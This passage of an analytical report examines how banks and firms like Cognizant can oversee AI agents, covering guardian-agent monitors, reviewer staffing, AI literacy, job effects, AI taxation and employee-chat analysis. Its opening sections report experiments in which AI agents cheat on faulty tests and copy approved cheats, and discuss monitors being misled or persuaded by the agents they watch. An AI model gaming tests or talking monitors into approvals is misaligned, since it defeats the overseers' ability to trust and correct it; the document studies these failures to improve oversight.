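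Mistakenly approving a cheat could do more harm than the cheat itself, because other agents may copy it. When agents were told in a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's approval, 68% still copied it, compared with 96% without the note. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% cheated if the shared record had left the cheat unlabelled, but 82% did once the record had marked it as accepted. These results favour Cognizant's plan to check actions before they take effect. They also suggest keeping blocked attempts out of any record that working agents can read, although Vaid hasn't tested whether removing them stops cheating from spreading.

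The size of the effect in a bank is hard to predict because all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

### Monitors with the same weaknesses

Guardian agents are AI agents themselves, so they can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI judge may make the same errors as the system it evaluates, or defer to it. If a payment agent misreads an ambiguous invoice, a guardian agent built on the same model may well misread it too.

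In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed and still rejected all but one of their cheats. This suggests that a monitor can catch plain rule-breaking even when it shares a model with the agents it checks. Sharing a model is probably more dangerous with unintentional mistakes, where neither the agent nor the monitor has any sign that something is wrong.

Cognizant doesn't say which models its guardian agents use. Using a different model from the one being watched should help, but it doesn't guarantee that errors are caught, since the agents in AI Village came from several companies and still treated the list of 93 contacts as real. Anthropic lets its monitor see the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. Cognizant's guardian agents need to follow the agents' conversation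 to notice a deadlock like the one over the card charge, which may make them easier to persuade.

### Harms that no rule names

A policy engine can enforce only the rules that somebody has written, and people can't write a rule against a kind of failure that nobody has imagined. The bank can set a limit on transfers because it knows about structuring.

Cognizant responds by having guardian agents look for unusual patterns as well. This should catch some unexpected problems, but it will often flag harmless behaviour and can miss harmful behaviour that looks ordinary. A bank can protect itself better by listing what an agent may do and forbidding everything else. An agent that can't create new payees can't pay a fraudulent one, whatever caused it to try. These limits also make the agent less useful. Reid and colleagues observe that companies often get agents through risk assessment by restricting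 them in this way, which leaves them with narrower, more procedural tasks.

Imperfect checks are still useful. Li (2025), in *Guarding the Age of Agents*, argues for security in several layers, covering an agent's prompts, actions, tools and network. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of harmful actions. Only 4% get past both if the misses are unrelated, but 20% do if both checks miss the same actions. A bank therefore gains most from combining checks that fail for different reasons. For example, a fixed limit on daily transfers still holds if someone deceives a guardian agent, and the guardian agent may detect fraud below the limit.

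Anthropic similarly writes that the check in its own system "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable", but it warns against using auto mode in place of careful human review when the stakes are high.

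## What is left to people: review, training and jobs

When software pauses an agent's risky payment for a person to review, the review helps only if that person decides better than the agent did. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga recommend that companies modernise human oversight of agents and invest in AI literacy, meaning an understanding of what AI systems can do and where they go wrong. They state each recommendation in a few words and don't describe what modern oversight would look like.

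In a May 2026 publication not under Banifatemi's name, Cognizant (2026) advocated "straight-through processing" from day one, in which a case normally runs from start to finish without stopping for a person. People would gradually move from being "in the loop", where they make the final decision at every critical step, to being "over the loop", where they govern the process as a whole. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) advises companies to keep clear boundaries for human approval on tasks with more serious consequences. A bank could follow both by letting AI agents answer balance enquiries alone while a person approves every new payee.

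### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an AI agent that pays a manufacturer's bills proposes to send $48,000 to a regular supplier whose bank details changed last week. The change may be routine, or a thief may have forged the email announcing it. The employee reviewing the payment needs to see the email itself, because the agent's summary may leave out an odd sender address. She also needs the company's rule on changed bank details, which might tell her to call the supplier on a number already on file. If her manager expects a decision every five minutes, she has a reason to skip that call. She should also be able to suspend the agent, in case it has accepted similar emails all morning.

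The companion report on agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) treats interruptibility, legibility and human oversight as separate principles. This is useful because a reviewer can have the ability to stop an agent but no way of knowing when to do so.

Someone also has to be responsible for the decision. Deloitte warns that people feel less responsible for decisions made by AI and are more likely to act dishonestly when they delegate decisions to it. In the example, the head of accounts payable is the natural choice because they can tighten the agent's limits and hire more reviewers. But the same manager pays the reviewers out of their own budget, and so has a reason to send them fewer cases. Someone outside the department, such as a compliance officer or an official in Banifatemi's position, should therefore set the minimum level of review.

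### How many reviewers it takes

These figures are illustrative and don't come from Cognizant. A company's agents take one million actions a day, its software sends 0.1% of them to people for review, and each review takes five minutes. That makes 1,000 reviews and about 83 hours of work a day, enough for 11 people on eight-hour shifts. If the agents also run at weekends and the reviewers work five days a week, the company needs about 15 people.

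If the software sends 1% instead, the company has 10,000 cases to review each day. That would take 833 hours of work, or 105 people. If the company kept only its eleven reviewers, they would have 32 seconds for each case, which is barely enough to read the supplier's email and not enough to call anyone.

Cases won't arrive evenly either. If eleven people cover day and night, about four are on duty at a time. If a faulty update makes an agent misread invoices and 300 cases arrive within an hour, those four need more than six hours to clear them. The company must then either hold the payments or let some through unchecked, and ideally it will have decided which in advance.

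Reviewers also make mistakes. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands. A bank's payments specialists would probably do better, because they know the work and have more at stake. But even if they refused three times that share, they would still approve most of the dangerous actions they saw.

Repetition may be part of the reason. Quinton Anderson, founder of the company Aigentsphere, argues in KBKAST's *Episode 382 Deep Dive* (2026) that asking people to approve task after task trains them to say yes. This is an opinion, not a finding, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case decides 96 in an eight-hour day. If one case in 100 is harmful, she will see about one a day, and if she approved everything, she would be right 99% of the time.

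A company can plant cases that its reviewers ought to refuse and soon learn what share they catch. Adding 20 of these a day to 1,000 real cases would take 100 more minutes of work. Without knowing that share, "a person checks it" gives little idea of how safe the result is.

### What AI literacy would have to include

Saadia Zahidi, a managing director of the World Economic Forum, said on a Forum podcast that people need roughly 30 hours of study for a basic understanding of AI and big data, and 137 hours to become more proficient. The figures come from the Forum's research with Cognizant. They amount to about four and 17 working days, so most companies can spare the time for basic training.

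Cognizant has trained more than 340,000 employees in AI, nearly its whole workforce, according to HRKatha. That total doesn't show how long the training lasted or what people could do afterwards. A general course won't teach a reviewer that a particular invoice agent tends to ignore sender addresses. She needs to practice on that agent's past errors, and to practice again after each update, because an update can change its weaknesses. Banifatemi's case for continuous checks therefore applies to training too.

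Managers need training, as reviewers do. Managers and executives decide whether 0.1% or 1% of actions go to review, but Deloitte reports that managers are not prepared to supervise AI and that many executives know too little about it to contribute to oversight.

### Banifatemi on jobs

In *Beyond efficiency* (2025), a Cognizant essay that he signed alone, Banifatemi writes that automation will inevitably absorb some roles and that leaders damage trust when they deny this. He says they should retrain people where possible, move them to other work where practical, and offer "fair exits when neither is realistic". He doesn't define a fair exit or estimate how many jobs will go, at Cognizant or elsewhere.

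Banifatemi mainly argues that companies should use AI for long-term resilience more than for short-term savings. He says leaders who chase efficiency and productivity without investing in people's ability to adapt end up with "brittle systems and burned-out teams". He expects the workers who succeed to be those who can interpret AI output, supply context that the system lacks and make a judgement when the data are not enough, which are also the skills of a good reviewer.

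Banifatemi's examples are less reassuring than he suggests. He writes that automated checkouts removed some retail roles but created others in digital merchandising. He doesn't say how many of each, and a cashier who loses her job may not get one of the new ones. In finance, he says, AI underwriting cut repetitive tasks and increased the need for specialists who can validate models. But junior underwriters presumably learned to recognise a bad loan partly by doing those repetitive tasks. A bank that automates those tasks will need another way to train the people who will check its AI in ten years.

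Banifatemi advises leaders to treat early AI deployments as experiments, start small, tell employees what is being tested and involve them in shaping how the agents work. He also wants companies to track results such as error rates and how long new staff take to settle in.

### Ravi Kumar S on amplifying labour and taxing AI

Ravi Kumar S, Cognizant's chief executive, has gone further into public policy than Banifatemi, whose essay doesn't discuss taxes. According to TIME's *Why Cognizant CEO Ravi Kumar S Wants to Tax AI Use* (2026), Kumar argues that AI should amplify human labour rather than eliminate it, and he wants the tax system to encourage this.

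In Cognizant's *When capital can think, who pays?* (2026), which Newsweek published first, Banifatemi and his colleagues Andreea Roberts and Simone Rodrigues propose temporarily taxing capital more and labour less. They reason that governments tax labour more heavily than capital because, in the past, investment created jobs. Companies pay no payroll tax on an AI agent that does a worker's tasks, so they have a growing incentive to automate instead of hiring.

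Suppose a clerk costs a company $60,000 in wages and $5,000 in payroll tax, while an agent that does the same work costs $62,000. The company saves $3,000 by choosing the agent. Without the payroll tax, it would save $2,000 by keeping the clerk. But if the agent costs $20,000, it is still cheaper than the clerk after the tax is removed. The proposal would therefore matter most where people and AI cost about the same, and it would need much higher taxes on AI to keep affecting the choice as agents became cheaper.

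Kumar and his co-authors acknowledge that higher taxes on capital could slow innovation or drive investment abroad, and that AI may eventually create more jobs than it destroys. They answer that the measure would last only until new jobs arrive. They don't propose a rate, an end date or a test for when the measure is no longer needed.

Kumar also leaves unclear what he would tax. In HFS Research's *Fireside chat* (May 2026), he said he was not arguing for a tax on capital, because capital would flee. In the World Economic Forum podcast, he proposed taxing digital labour that eliminates tasks, but not AI that amplifies people. The two would be hard to tell apart, because the same software can be used either way. If an agent lets ten clerks handle twice as many claims, their employer can serve twice as many customers or dismiss five clerks.

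Cognizant would both lose and gain from Kumar's proposal. At the company's AI Forum on June 5, Kumar put the labour that agents could take over in large companies' operations at $4.5 trillion and described it as part of Cognizant's market (Cognizant, 2026). A tax on replacing workers would shrink that market, which makes his proposal somewhat more credible. But Cognizant also has many employees, so it would gain from lower taxes on labour.

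Kumar expects AI to create more entry-level work. He said in the podcast that Cognizant hired 12,000 graduates two years ago and 20,000 last year, and would hire more than 20,000 this year. These figures cover only hiring, so they don't show whether the company has more jobs overall. He also expects new work in verification, judgement and accountability, much of which would be review.

Cognizant already distinguishes such work in its pricing. Kumar told HFS Research that the company's rate card has four levels: manual labour, human labour verified by machines, machine labour verified by humans, and fully autonomous labour. He gave no prices. If the autonomous level is cheaper, clients will have an ongoing reason to drop the human check.

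### The workplace-chat project

Cognizant's use of its employees' conversations is a hard case for both men's ideas. Kumar explained at the June forum that the company uses AI to analyse emails, meetings, chats and other internal systems and find sales opportunities. According to People Matters' *Cognizant identified $200 million in new business by analysing employee interactions*, the system combines signals from sales, delivery, customer support and finance into a digital picture of each customer account. Cognizant developed it with Workfabric, a startup co-founded by Rohan Murty.

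In one example, the system detected that a client was under pressure to cut engineering costs and was scrutinizing its spending on quality assurance. It recommended that Cognizant's sales team offer a cheaper way to run it. Kumar credits the project with adding about $200 million in potential sales to the company's pipeline and expects $1 billion by the end of 2026.

The company's case for the project is reasonable. In a firm this large, one team often doesn't know what another has learned about the same client, and the system can also warn of trouble in a project before it grows. Outlook Business' *Employee Emails, Meetings, Chats* reports that Cognizant also uses the system to match employees to projects based on the work they have done, not only on their CVs. This could help employees who do their jobs well but have trouble describing their work.

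The privacy objection is that people wrote these messages for another purpose. An employee might tell a colleague in a chat that a client is exhausting her and that she is thinking of leaving. The system could reasonably treat this as a project risk, but her manager would then learn something she never meant to tell him. The objection also applies to clients, since Kumar spoke of "listening to conversations of our clients". A client's engineer who mentions a budget cut to the support team may not expect a sales offer to follow.

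Outlook Business and People Matters describe what the system analyses, but neither reports what consent employees gave, whether they can opt out, who can read the results or how long Cognizant keeps the data. When Cognizant (2025) announced plans to use Workfabric's technology in client work, it promised to help ensure "governance, privacy, and security", but that promise is too general to show how employees' chats are handled.

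Cognizant has been more specific about a different tool, ProHance, which records keystrokes, cursor movement and application use on some projects. According to Business Today (2025), the company said employees knew about the tracking, had consented to it and would not have their performance judged by it. But consent means less if someone could lose a project by refusing. Firstpost cites critics who say that constant tracking damages morale and pushes people to adjust their behavior to what the tool records. The chat project could have a similar effect if employees started writing messages to influence the system that assigns their next project.

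Banifatemi does not appear to have commented on the chat project. In his Cognizant essay, seven months before the forum, he praised AI agents as "living archives" that preserve knowledge when people leave. The sales part of the project fits that description well. He also warned there that employees may feel monitored, and wrote that the best people will expect AI to amplify their impact, not monitor their productivity.

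Matching staff to projects is harder to reconcile with that warning, because it affects individual careers. An employee who solves problems by phone leaves fewer written records than one who writes long emails, and could lose a good assignment without learning why. If Cognizant followed Banifatemi's advice on early deployments, it would tell employees which messages the system reads and give them a say in how it uses those messages. It could also let employees see and correct their profiles, and exclude private chats.
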